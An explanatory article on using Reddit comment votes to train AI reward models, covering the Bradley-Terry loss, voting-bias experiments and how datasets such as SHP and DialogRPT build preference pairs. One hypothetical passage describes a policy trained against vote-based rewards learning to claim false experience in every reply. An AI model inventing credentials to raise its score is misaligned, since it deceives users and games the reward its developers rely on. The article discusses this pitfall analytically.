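# Do Reddit upvotes predict what people find helpful in an AI assistant?

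## Reddit scores, reward models and different meanings of "helpful"

Reddit is a discussion website divided into topic communities called subreddits, each with its own members, rules and moderators. Users write posts and comment on them, and anyone with an account can upvote or downvote either. A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes, so twelve upvotes and four downvotes give a score of 9. Because so many posts are questions, two decades of voting have left a public record of how readers ranked the answers.

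Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude need similar verdicts. After its initial training, a language model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's choices between replies, fit a second model, called the reward model, to those choices, and then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Given a prompt and a reply, the reward model (some papers call it a preference model) returns a number meant to estimate how much people would prefer that reply. The language model being trained is called the policy. If Reddit votes could replace the collected choices, a developer could build a reward model without paying people to compare replies.

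Using Reddit votes would save a lot of paid annotation. *HelpSteer2*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, describes how NVIDIA built a dataset of rated assistant replies. About 1,000 annotators worked on it through a contractor, with at least three rating each reply, and about half of the annotations were discarded. The final dataset covers 10,681 prompts with two replies each. For Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), Stanford researchers scraped about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, some thirty-six times as many comparisons, which voters had already judged for their own reasons. *WorldPM*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), also uses forum data because hand annotation is hard to scale up. The votes are free in that nobody has to commission them, but users own what they write, and Reddit licenses copying it on terms that Reddit can revoke.

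### How developers fit a reward model to pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to the same prompt and a label for the one that somebody preferred. For example, in prompt x, a home baker asks why her bread comes out dense. Reply y₀ explains that the dough probably needed longer to rise and how to test it with a finger. Reply y₁ recommends another brand of flour. A reader prefers y₀.

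The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). To connect such numbers with people's choices, they commonly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = sigmoid(r(x, y₀) − r(x, y₁)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Training then adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

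loss = −log P(the reply that the person preferred)

Suppose the model gives y₀ a score of 1.5 and y₁ a score of 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the probability of the reader's actual choice, y₀, is 0.77 and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.26. If the reader had preferred y₁, the advice about flour, the same scores would have given a probability of 0.23 and a loss of 1.46. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in scores has size 1 − P, which is 0.23 when the reader prefers y₀ and 0.77 when she prefers y₁. Training therefore makes the largest corrections on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

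The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a 1.5 on the bread question can't be compared with a 1.5 on a question about tax. This suits Reddit fairly well, since a score of 40 may be high in a small subreddit and unremarkable in a large one. The formula also has no term for why readers chose an answer. If they upvoted the advice about rising because of a joke in its last line, training may well raise the scores of answers with jokes. It has no term for who chose either, so a pair from a subreddit and a pair from a paid annotator enter the loss in the same way.

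Finished reward models are usually tested on pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure, on which a model that scores at random reaches 50%. A pair scored 1.5 against 0.3 counts the same as one scored 0.31 against 0.30. Often no model could reach 100%, because readers disagree. If seven readers in ten would choose the advice about rising and three the advice about flour, even a perfect model of those readers matches only 70% of their individual choices. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose choices the test pairs record.

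### Who judges, and what they are judging

Reddit doesn't ask voters whether an answer is helpful. *What Is Reddit?*, a journal article on the site, takes an upvote to mean that the user likes the content or at least thinks it worth other users' time. Pew Research Center defines votes more loosely, as a way for users to indicate their opinion of something they have read. Voters can see the question, the competing comments and the public scores, and are usually not the person who asked. The score combines the votes of whoever happened to vote. The Stanford researchers intend the labels in SHP to reflect helpfulness, and they picked subreddits such as askculinary and legaladvice because they expected members there to value answers for being helpful. This is an interpretation of the votes, though a reasonable one. The researchers add that the higher-scoring comment is not necessarily more factual.

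HH-RLHF is Anthropic's published set of comparisons between assistant replies. It records individual choices that people were asked to make, and has separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited crowdworkers on the job platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork. In the helpfulness part, a worker typed her own request, saw two replies, picked "the more helpful and honest response" and continued the conversation from there. In the harmlessness part, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Annotator comparisons are choices like these, made by people whom a developer recruits to judge assistant replies, usually under instructions.

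Bai and colleagues left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the workers' intuition, but in their longer instructions they described an ideal assistant that helps as a friend or an expert would, keeps practical answers concise, and doesn't make anything up. In one of their sample replies, the assistant answers a question about introducing a new dog to the family cat and credits its advice to its son, who is good with animals. They class the reply as misleading and dishonest, because an AI has no son. The same remark would be ordinary in a Reddit comment, and perhaps persuasive.

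HelpSteer2 gives its annotators much fuller guidance. They rate every reply from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reply earns a 4 for helpfulness if it is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". Most of the prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, so the annotator has to work out what a stranger wanted. In one example from the guidelines, a question ends with "Yes or No?". The reply "No" earns a 4, and a full sentence with the same content earns a 3. Two replies to the same prompt become a preference pair whenever they receive different ratings.

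Visitors to Chatbot Arena get no such guidance. The site, now known as LMArena, is free and open to anyone. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask only for a comparison because it is difficult to hold so many different people to one grading rubric. One visitor may vote for accuracy and another for tidy formatting. Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE), used these votes to build a test for reward models. Its human part, PPE-Human, has 16,038 preference pairs from 6,120 people, and a separate part checks whether a reward model can tell verifiably correct answers from wrong ones.

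An expert can judge things that other judges have to take on trust. A physician who reads an answer about chest pain can see whether it is right, whether it is safe and what it leaves out, which the patient mostly cannot. Dataset builders account for this gap. For example, Wang and colleagues filtered prompts with program code out of HelpSteer2 because their annotators had no expertise in coding. But experts can also miss problems, since an answer that satisfies the physician may be one the patient cannot follow.

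The last judge is a language model such as GPT-4. Developers give it the prompt, the two replies and a written instruction, and take its output as the verdict. The sample instruction in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth as aspects to consider. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, recommends the method as a scalable way to approximate human preferences, which are otherwise very expensive to collect. Agreement between a reward model and such a judge is indirect evidence of what people prefer.

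RewardBench, the test set released by Lambert and colleagues, can't be neatly assigned to any of these judges. It has 2,985 prompts across chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected reply. For many of them, the choice doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For example, working code is chosen over code with a bug, and refusing a dangerous request is chosen over complying with it. A reward model may therefore score well more because it can spot errors than because it can predict what people like.

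In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the person who asked the question also picks the reply, whereas on Reddit the asker has at most one vote among many. The text differs too, since people wrote the comments in SHP, while language models generated nearly all the replies in the assistant datasets. Testing a Reddit-trained reward model on assistant replies therefore changes both the judges and the kind of text, so a poor result doesn't by itself show which change caused it.

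### Three claims about transfer

Somebody who reports that Reddit votes "work" as training data may mean any of three things.

- Direct transfer: a reward model trained on votes, with no further training, predicts another group's judgements. The test is pairwise accuracy on that group's preference pairs.
- Votes are a useful first stage: a reward model ends up better if developers train it on votes first and on a small set of annotator comparisons afterwards, a procedure known as preference model pre-training (PMP). The test sets it beside a reward model that had the same annotator comparisons and no votes.
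- A policy trained on votes becomes more helpful, whether developers use a vote-trained reward model or train the policy on well-scored comments directly. The test is what people make of its replies.

The baker's question shows how votes could fail to transfer directly and still be useful as a first stage of training. Suppose the voters in a baking subreddit favour comments that name the real fault in the loaf, and also favour short ones. Annotators who compare assistant replies want the real fault named too, but they prefer a fuller explanation. A reward model trained only on the votes would then lose on length whatever it gained on diagnosis, leaving its accuracy on the annotators' pairs near 50%. A few hundred annotator comparisons might be enough to reverse the preference for brevity but far too few to teach a model about dough, so training on the votes first could still help. With millions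 of annotator comparisons, however, that first stage might add nothing, even if the votes transferred well directly.

Now suppose that voters don't mind length but reward commenters who mention thirty years in the trade. Two assistant replies will seldom differ on that point, so the reward model separates them by diagnosis and agrees well with the annotators, which means direct transfer holds. But training a policy against this reward model would make the policy worse. Claiming thirty years of experience always raises the score, so training pushes the policy to make the claim in every reply, and annotators working under Anthropic's instructions would mark those replies down as dishonest.

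Conversely, a reward model that does no better than chance at choosing between two competent replies can still improve a language model. A language model with no assistant training may respond to a question about bread with three more questions about bread. A reward model that can distinguish an answer from a non-answer would make it much more useful.

So we can't tell from a reward model's accuracy on pairs how a policy trained with it will turn out. That takes a further experiment, which Frick and colleagues ran for the reward models in their benchmark. They trained copies of one language model, each on the choices of a different reward model, then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compared them without knowing which was which.

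## Who votes on Reddit, and what makes a comment score high

A Reddit comment's score depends partly on how many people saw it and how the first voters voted. Readers see comments in an order set by earlier votes, usually with a score beside each one. They can vote on one comment without reading the rest, or not vote at all. Chatbot Arena visitors, by contrast, compare two replies side by side without knowing what anyone else thought of them. If visibility and early votes have a large effect on Reddit scores, the difference between two comments' scores is weak evidence of which was more helpful.

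### From users to voters

The latest national figures on Reddit's users come from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), a survey of 5,022 US adults between February and June 2025. It found that 26% of adults use Reddit, up from 18% four years earlier, according to Slashdot's *New Research Finds America's Top Social Media Sites*. Adults under 30 are significantly more likely to use it than older adults, according to a summary of the survey by MarketingProfs, a trade publication. The survey doesn't cover users outside the US.

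Most users probably don't vote. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cite a rule of thumb that about 90% of social media users only look, 9% edit or vote, and 1% contribute anything new. They estimate that very few of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view, though they acknowledge that their data don't show this directly. Pew's figures count everyone who uses the site, so we can't infer from them how old the voters are or how much they know about topics such as bread or tenancy law.

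### How a comment collects its votes

Suppose the home baker posts her question about dense bread in a baking subreddit. Someone recommends another brand of flour within five minutes. Three hours later, somebody else explains that the dough needed longer to rise.

By default, Reddit sorts comments by "best", which Glenski and Weninger describe as the ratio of upvotes to downvotes. It ranks each comment only against other replies to the same post or comment, so an excellent reply to an unpopular comment stays low on the page. In a long thread, Reddit initially shows only the top 200 comments, and readers who stop early don't see the lower ones. An early comment that gets a few upvotes therefore moves up, where more people read it and upvote it. The explanation about rising starts with no votes, below a comment that already has some, after many of the thread's readers have left.

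Exposure is the number of people who saw a comment and could have voted on it. Roughly:

expected score = 1 + exposure × (share of viewers who upvote − share who downvote)

If 1,000 people see the advice about flour, and 5% upvote it and 1% downvote it, its score will be about 41. If 200 people see the explanation about rising, and 12% upvote it and 2% downvote it, its score will be about 21. The explanation gets a lower score even though its readers liked it much more. Researchers who collect the data later can see the scores but not how many people saw each comment.

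Herding is the effect of a visible score on later votes. It can happen even when readers are equally likely to see each comment. A reader who sees a score of 41 beside the advice about flour may take it more seriously, or may simply join in, and upvote a comment she would have ignored at a score of 2. Moderators can weaken this effect by hiding comment scores for a fixed period, an option Reddit has offered since 2013, according to Tausczik and Cupani's *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*.

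A comment may get many upvotes both early and late because it is good, because it is well placed, or because later voters follow earlier ones (herding). Researchers have to assign early votes at random to measure how much an early vote by itself affects later voting.

### Experiments with a random vote

In "Social Influence Bias", published in *Science* in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment on 101,281 comments. They randomly gave some comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone as a control group. The experiment ran for five months on a news-aggregation site that they can't name for legal reasons. The site was not Reddit, but Aral told MIT News that it operates along similar lines.

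When researchers randomly upvoted a comment, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to upvote it than if the researchers had left it alone. These comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. A random downvote had no such lasting effect, because it attracted both further downvotes and upvotes from people who wanted to correct it, and the two cancelled out.

Glenski and Weninger point out that comments on that site appeared in order of time, not popularity. An extra vote therefore couldn't move a comment up the page, which makes the 25% a fairly clean measure of herding. An upvote might still have worked by attracting more generous voters, but Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a blog post about the experiment, reports little evidence of this. The same groups of users gave a larger share of upvotes when they saw the higher score, so he concludes that people's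 opinions of the comments changed at least to some extent. Stories about politics, business, and culture and society showed herding, while those about economics, IT, general news and "fun" did not. If Reddit follows the same pattern, herding may affect technical advice less than political argument, but one site is weak evidence for that.

Glenski and Weninger ran their experiment on Reddit from September 2013 to the end of January 2014. Every two minutes, one program picked the newest post on the site, and another picked the newest comment on a post that was rising fast. Each program then randomly cast an upvote, a downvote or no vote, either immediately or after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, it recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Their table of samples lists 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, though the introduction gives 128,316 comments.

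A random upvote raised a post's final score by 11.02% on average, and a random downvote lowered it by 5.15%. For comments, a random upvote did not significantly change the average final score, but a random downvote lowered it by 37.4% and made a comment 46.6% less likely to reach a score of 2,000.

For comments, this is nearly the reverse of what Muchnik, Aral and Taylor found. Glenski and Weninger attribute the difference to Reddit's practice of ranking comments by their votes. In a busy thread, one early downvote may be enough to push a comment out of the 200 that readers see, leaving few people to offset it with upvotes. On the site Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied, a downvoted comment stayed where it was and readers voted it back up. The explanation seems plausible, but Glenski and Weninger couldn't test it because they didn't record where each comment stood in its thread.

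A random upvote may still affect a comment's score, even though Glenski and Weninger found no effect on the average. A few comments score in the thousands while most get no votes at all, which makes the average unstable. When they compared the whole distributions of scores instead, they found that a random upvote shifted the distribution. The shift was weaker the longer the program waited to vote, and it was no longer significant at the level they used for votes cast an hour after the comment appeared. The first hour seems to matter more for comments than for posts.

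On Reddit, visible score and position on the page change together, so this experiment can't separate herding from exposure. But the combined effect matters most for training on the scores, and it is large when the stray vote is a downvote. Glenski and Weninger describe users who deliberately downvote whatever ranks just above their own contribution in order to overtake it, though they don't know how common this is. In a preference pair made from two comments in one thread, whoever wrote the higher-scoring comment may therefore have downvoted the other.

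### Does the better post still win?

Voting on new material takes a little effort and benefits all the other readers, but each reader can leave it to someone else. Eric Gilbert's "Widespread Underprovision on Reddit" (2013) argues that too many readers do leave it to others. According to Nieman Lab's article on his study, *On Reddit, good links rise to the top* (2013), users overlooked about half of Reddit's most popular links when they were first submitted, even though the links were no different then.

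*Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored* (Olson, 2015) found that roughly 52% of all Reddit posts from August 2014 had a score of 1 or less, which Olson treats as a sign that hardly anybody saw them. A post starts at 1, so a score of 1 usually means that nobody voted, and training a model to treat it as a negative verdict would confuse a lack of votes with disapproval. This is probably a bigger problem for comments than for links, because another user can resubmit an overlooked link later, while an overlooked comment stays in its old thread.

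Votes might still give a fairly good ranking of the material that people do see. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, tried to measure this on Reddit and Hacker News, a similar site for technology news. He defines an article's quality as the score it would have received if the same number of people had seen each article, without seeing any scores.

He first shows how much exposure can distort the result. He picked out Hacker News articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. The page they started on depended mainly on what else was in the ranking at the time. Articles that started on the first page reached a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second.

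To correct for this, Stoddard recorded the votes and positions of articles every ten minutes between 26 May and 6 June 2014. He then fitted a model in which the number of votes that article i receives in one interval, while in position j, has this expected value:

expected votes = exp(pⱼ + qᵢ + a × age + b × log(current score))

Here pⱼ is the attention that position j attracts, qᵢ the appeal of the article, a the effect of its age, and b the effect of its visible score. The exponential makes these effects multiply, so a position with twice the attention doubles the expected votes for any article there. The model can estimate p and q separately because the same article collects votes in, say, position 8 and later in position 30, and several articles pass through position 8. For Reddit, Stoddard then multiplied exp(qᵢ) by the share of the article's votes that were upvotes minus the share that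 were downvotes, to estimate quality without the effects of position, age and herding. In two of the five subreddits he had to drop the score term, because with it the model gave implausible values for the top positions.

Nobody knows the true quality of a Reddit post, so Stoddard tested the method on data from MusicLab, an earlier experiment with unknown songs. In eight "worlds", visitors saw the songs ordered by previous downloads, with the counts shown. In a ninth, visitors saw the songs in random order without counts. A model fitted to the first eight worlds, where the order and counts distorted downloads, predicted downloads in the ninth very well, apart from a constant factor.

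On Reddit, the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score (1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no relation) ranged from 0.54 in a world news subreddit to 0.75 in one for interesting facts. On Hacker News it was 0.80. Stoddard found few mediocre articles among the most popular and few very good ones with low scores. The relationship was stronger than he had expected, and stronger than the experiments with random votes alone might suggest.

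There are reasons to discount these correlations somewhat. Stoddard studied posts, mostly links, rather than comments. He had to exclude posts that fell out of view before producing enough data, and the median Reddit article in his sample had 38 votes. He also estimated quality from the same votes that make up the final scores, so a lucky run of upvotes raises both. Still, the correlations suggest that among posts that get a fair amount of attention, the ones voters like better usually score higher. Stanford's SHP dataset accounts for exposure more simply, with a rule about which of the two comments appeared first.

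Stoddard corrects for the effect of placement, but his "quality" still measures only how much something appeals to voters and doesn't show why they upvoted it. A joke that everyone would upvote has high quality by this definition.

### What voters reward

Reddit tells users to upvote whatever contributes to the discussion and not to downvote something just because they dislike it, but users don't have to comply. Lu (2026), in *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, notes that users openly discuss voting by agreement or taste instead.

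Lu showed 180 participants a post about a family conflict and one reply with advice, on a page that imitated Reddit. They could upvote the reply, downvote it or do neither, and then chose a reason from a list. Of the 147 who upvoted, 56 did so because they agreed with the advice, 47 because they thought it valuable, and 39 because they liked it. Only two chose a reason about seeing more such advice or making it more visible in the forum, though upvotes affect visibility. One participant who upvoted the reply added, "I think it is comforting but not that helpful".

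About a third of the upvotes in this experiment expressed something close to helpfulness, but an upvote looks the same whatever the reason for it. The proportion might well differ for a question about tax, where readers are less likely to have feelings about the answer. Lu used a single scenario, and participants chose their reasons from a list, so they may have picked the closest one that sounded respectable. Agreement and value also overlap, since we mostly agree with advice we think would work.

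Lu's experiment also tested two features of replies that assistants could learn from votes. In an earlier analysis of 6,621 advice comments on Reddit, Lu had found that these features were the most strongly associated with higher scores: information about the adviser ("background") and praise or support for the person asking ("encouragement"). The experiment used versions of the same advice with background, encouragement, both or neither. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the adviser's competence at 5.59 when the reply opened with background and 5.10 when it had neither feature. With both, they were more willing to follow the advice themselves (5.56 against 5.00). Their ratings of whether the advice could help solve the problem didn't differ significantly between the versions.

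The background thus made the adviser seem more competent, but it didn't make the advice seem more likely to work. A commenter who mentions that she raised three sons may be giving readers real evidence about how far to trust her. An assistant trained to imitate whatever earns votes can only invent such experience, and Bai and colleagues marked down the reply about the dog and the cat for doing this. Encouragement is easier to imitate honestly, since an assistant can truthfully tell a worried parent that the question is a good one, though it can also overdo the encouragement.

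Humour has a similar effect, at least in large general subreddits. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted 1,000 excellent examples to train a language model as an assistant. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users also vote, by automatically collecting top-scoring answers and filtering them for length and style. They selected Reddit examples by hand because, quite often, "witty, sarcastic comments will obtain more votes than serious, informative comments". They used only two subreddits, taking 150 stories and other pieces of creative writing from one for fiction. From AskReddit, which is open to questions of every kind, they took only questions, for testing, because the top answers weren't necessarily reliable.

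Zhou and colleagues offer this as their impression and give no counts. AskReddit is also a poor place to look for serious answers, so their remark applies less to the subreddits that the Stanford researchers chose for SHP. Even on Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues removed answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers, because an assistant shouldn't sound like that. High-scoring forum answers can therefore be accurate and serious but still written in a style that doesn't suit an assistant.

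### Voters beside annotators

Unlike the people whose choices make up the usual assistant datasets, Reddit voters can see how others have voted.

| | Reddit voters | HH-RLHF crowdworkers | HelpSteer2 annotators | Chatbot Arena users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Account holders who happen to read the thread | Workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | About 1,000 people working through a contractor | Anyone who visits the site |
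| Did they ask the question? | Almost never | Yes | No, mostly ChatGPT users did | Yes |
| What they are told | Upvote what contributes to the discussion (a request, not a rule) | Pick the more helpful and honest reply (helpfulness part) | Rate five qualities from 0 to 4, with detailed guidelines | Pick a reply, a tie or "both are bad" |
| Do they see others' votes? | Usually, unless moderators hide the scores | No | No | No |
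| What they gain | No pay, but some influence on what others see | Pay | Pay | Free use of the models and an answer to their question |

Reddit voters can scroll past a comment, but paid annotators have to judge the prompts they are given, even if the subject bores them or they don't understand it. Annotators may also hurry, so their employers have to check for that. In Lu's experiment, 22 of the 180 participants chose not to vote. One explained that they didn't know the whole situation and that the person with the problem should decide whether the advice helps. If people on Reddit abstain for such reasons, the remaining voters will be more interested in the subject and more confident about it than a random reader, though not necessarily better informed.

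Voters in a baking subreddit have to guess which oven the person asking has and whether she understood the reply. HelpSteer2's annotators have to guess too, but a Chatbot Arena visitor who asks about her own bread knows both. The subreddit's voters judge an answer partly by whether it would interest them or apply to their own kitchens, so a general explanation of fermentation may outscore the one sentence the baker needed.

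The writers have incentives too. Srinivasan (2023) analyses posting on Reddit as labour that people supply in return for attention. A commenter who wants attention writes for the thread's whole audience, not just the asker. Answering early, while the thread is still rising, helps, and an entertaining half-answer after ten minutes may well get more votes than a thorough one the next day. The comments in a dataset of votes therefore reflect both what scored well and what people thought would. Developers who compare two replies from a language model don't face this particular problem, because those replies weren't written to compete for a place in a thread.

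### When the crowd knows more

Many voters together can judge better than one trained annotator, even if each voter is less reliable. Suppose that a careful annotator picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, and that each voter does so 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of 25 voters will then be right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 voters about 98%.

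A single annotator isn't obviously more reliable than that. When Zhou and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the same 50 comparisons of assistant replies, two workers agreed 82% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Some of the disagreement will be differences in taste, but we can't tell from a single label whether it reflects taste or error.

In a subreddit for cooking or law, voters may also know things that a general annotator doesn't. HelpSteer2 leaves out program code because general annotators may not know enough to judge it. Readers of a programming subreddit could run the code, and one of them may reply to a broken answer and explain the fault to later voters. Moderators help too. Zhou and colleagues credit Stack Exchange's moderators and active members with keeping its standards high, and in a subreddit where moderators delete jokes, useful answers face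 much less competition from humor.

The calculation assumes that people vote independently, but herding makes later votes depend on earlier ones. In the extreme case, everyone after the fifth voter copies the majority of the first five. The majority of the 101 votes is then right only as often as a majority of five would be, about 68% of the time, although the score looks just as impressive. Real threads must fall somewhere between full independence and complete copying. The 25% increase that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured is far from complete copying.

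Adding voters doesn't correct for a preference that most of them share. If 60% of readers prefer the wittier answer to the more useful one, a majority of 101 independent voters will choose the wittier one about 98% of the time. A larger crowd makes the score a more reliable measure of what the majority likes. In a moderated subreddit full of practitioners, the majority may often prefer the correct answer, and a few dozen votes there could be more informative than one paid rater's opinion. But a comment's score doesn't show how many of the voters have experience with the subject.

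## How comment scores are turned into preference pairs

A Reddit thread with 50 comments contains 1,225 possible pairs, and in many of them one comment has the higher score. The easiest way to get training data is to label that comment as preferred. But early comments have more readers, so these labels often favour the earlier comment. Stanford's SHP has the strictest rule against this. Microsoft's DialogRPT has a looser one, and Anthropic and Alibaba describe no rule about time for their Reddit pairs.

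### What goes into SHP

The Stanford researchers chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts are usually questions or instructions. They also wanted comments to be based on something more objective than personal experience, so they accepted askscience but not AskAmericans. Their 18 subreddits include askbaking, legaladvice, askhistorians and askvet.

These subreddits contribute unequally, with 62,888 pairs from askengineers and 3,041 from asksocialscience. The two cooking subreddits supply a quarter of the dataset, while askdocs, for medical questions, supplies less than 2%. Nearly a fifth comes from changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and asksciencefiction, where they ask about fictional worlds. Readers there may well upvote the most persuasive or inventive comment, which isn't always the most helpful one.

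Reddit makes it hard to download more than a subreddit's 1,000 top posts. The researchers started from those and used Reddit's search function to find 25 similar posts for each, which gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. They kept only unedited text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10, and took at most 50 comments from each. They left out adult content and any comments by moderators, deleted users or the person who asked.

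Both comments in a pair must also have a score of at least 2, so at least one reader upvoted each of them. This avoids mistaking a comment that nobody voted on for a bad one, but it also removes comments that readers voted down. If dangerous advice to the home baker about her oven ends up at −6, for example, it never enters SHP. A reward model trained on SHP therefore learns to tell fairly popular answers from more popular ones, but trains on few answers that readers rejected.

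### The later comment has to win

SHP includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later than the other, or at the same time. An earlier comment has more time to collect votes, so if it still scores lower, readers presumably preferred the later one. If the earlier comment scores higher, its extra exposure might explain the result.

The numbered list of conditions on the dataset card, the page that documents SHP, reverses this order and requires the preferred comment to be the earlier one. This must be a slip, because the explanation higher up on the card has the order right. The data field seconds_difference also has it right. It records how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and the researchers note that it is never negative.

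For example, if 1,000 people see an early comment and its net approval (the share who upvote it minus the share who downvote it) is 5%, its expected score is 1 + 50 = 51. A later comment reaches 400 people and has a net approval of 10%, so its expected score is 41. Going by raw scores, we would label the early comment as preferred, although the later one has twice the net approval. SHP drops this pair. If 600 people had seen the later comment, its expected score would have been 61, and SHP would have included the pair with the correct label.

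Timing alone can produce a large gap in scores. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of Reddit threads about mental health, found that the average quality of comments stayed mostly stable after a thread's first hour. To estimate the advantage of being early, it simulated voters who arrive at a steady rate and upvote at random among the comments already there. If the second of two comments appears halfway through the voting, the first gets all of the early votes and half of the later ones. That gives it 75% of the upvotes, three times as many as the second. The gap is probably wider with real voters, who pay more attention to comments that already rank high.

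The rule excludes many valid pairs from SHP, such as one in which an excellent answer posted after five minutes outscores a poor one posted three hours later. Since earlier comments usually score higher, the researchers must have discarded more than half of the pairs that met their other conditions, but Reddit has so many comments that enough pairs remained.

SHP's rule about time may also introduce a new bias, because the preferred comment is almost always the later one. Late comments differ from early ones in ways that have little to do with quality. Their writers have read the thread, so they write things like "everyone here is blaming the yeast". A reward model could learn to score such phrases highly because they tend to appear in late comments. In a dataset without the rule, where the preferred comment is usually the earlier one, the model could learn to give them low scores.

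The same group, Stanford NLP, later released a larger collection, *SHP-2* (2023), which uses the same rule. The group reports that it contains 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. The researchers kept Stack Exchange answers with negative scores because they think a negative score there probably means the answer is wrong.

One of Stanford NLP's example pairs comes from Stack Exchange's site for academics. Someone who reviewed a paper anonymously asks what to say if the paper's author brings it up. One answer is that it's fine to tell the truth. Another, posted more than six hours later, is an anecdote about the physicist Howard Percy Robertson, who refereed a paper co-written by Einstein and, as far as anyone knows, never revealed it. The anecdote scored 5 and the direct answer scored 2, so the anecdote is the preferred reply. Readers may have found it more useful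 or just enjoyed the story.

### When the rule picks the wrong comment

SHP's rule assumes that the earlier comment had at least as many readers as the later one. This assumption can fail when a thread becomes popular only after both comments have been posted.

In a hypothetical quiet thread, 50 people see the first comment, and one of them downvotes it early on. Six hours later, a second comment appears, gets two quick upvotes and moves to the top. The thread then becomes popular. New readers bring the second comment's audience to 2,000, but only 350 of them scroll down to the first. If the first comment has a net approval of 10% among its 400 readers, its score is 41. If the second has a net approval of 5% among its 2,000 readers, its score is 101. Because the later comment has the higher score, SHP includes the pair and labels that comment as preferred, despite its lower net approval.

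The data don't show how many people saw each comment, so nobody can tell from them whether a late comment overtook an earlier one because more people saw it. This can't be common in threads that are already busy, since the early comments there hold the top positions. But the researchers began with each subreddit's most successful posts, and some of those will have started slowly.

### Looser rules about time

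Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, used Reddit to teach a model which replies people find engaging. They argue that a single annotator can't judge this, because it takes something closer to a collective vote. They made 40.7 million pairs from 2011 and 2012 comments, based on net upvotes, and trained one of their DialogRPT models on them.

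Both replies in a DialogRPT pair answer the same comment or post and appeared within an hour of each other. The gap between their scores must exceed a threshold, so that a single vote can't decide the label. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes can only be the rejected one in a pair, so DialogRPT's training data, unlike SHP, includes replies that readers disliked.

Gao and colleagues let either reply win if the two were posted within an hour of each other, so they keep many good pairs that SHP would drop. But an hour is a long time in a busy thread, since the random votes that Glenski and Weninger cast had the most effect when a comment was new. For whole posts, *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017) reports a mean score of about 64 for those submitted at 6 a.m. and about 93 for those submitted at 7 a.m. The difference should be smaller between two comments in one thread,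 because they share the same post.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) bases its labels only on upvotes. The Anthropic researchers paired comment sequences that differ only in the final comment, and labelled the one whose final comment had more upvotes as better. This gave them 1.1 million training pairs. They excluded deleted comments and bots, and used only subreddits that they believed had the best data. These include askscience and AskHistorians, but also Showerthoughts, WritingPrompts and mildlyinteresting, where few people ask for help.

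Their method for Stack Exchange is less sensitive to small differences in upvotes. It scores each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer. Only answers with different scores can form a pair. Without an acceptance, 11 to 21 upvotes all give a score of 4, so answers with 12 and 20 upvotes can't form a pair. Because of the rounding, answers with 21 and 22 upvotes can, even though they differ by only one.

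For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues randomly drew two responses with different net votes from each post. They collected 800,000 pairs each from Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange to compare the forums. On Stack Exchange, they counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote, which makes little difference to an answer with hundreds of votes.

| | Reddit pairs | Rule about time | Required gap in votes | Comments that readers voted down |
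|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (SHP) | 385,563 | The preferred comment is the later one | Any | Left out |
| Gao and colleagues (DialogRPT) | 40.7 million | Both within an hour | Above a threshold | Only as the rejected reply |
| Askell and colleagues | 1.1 million | None described | Any | No rule described |
| Wang and colleagues (WorldPM) | 800,000 | None described | Any | No rule described |

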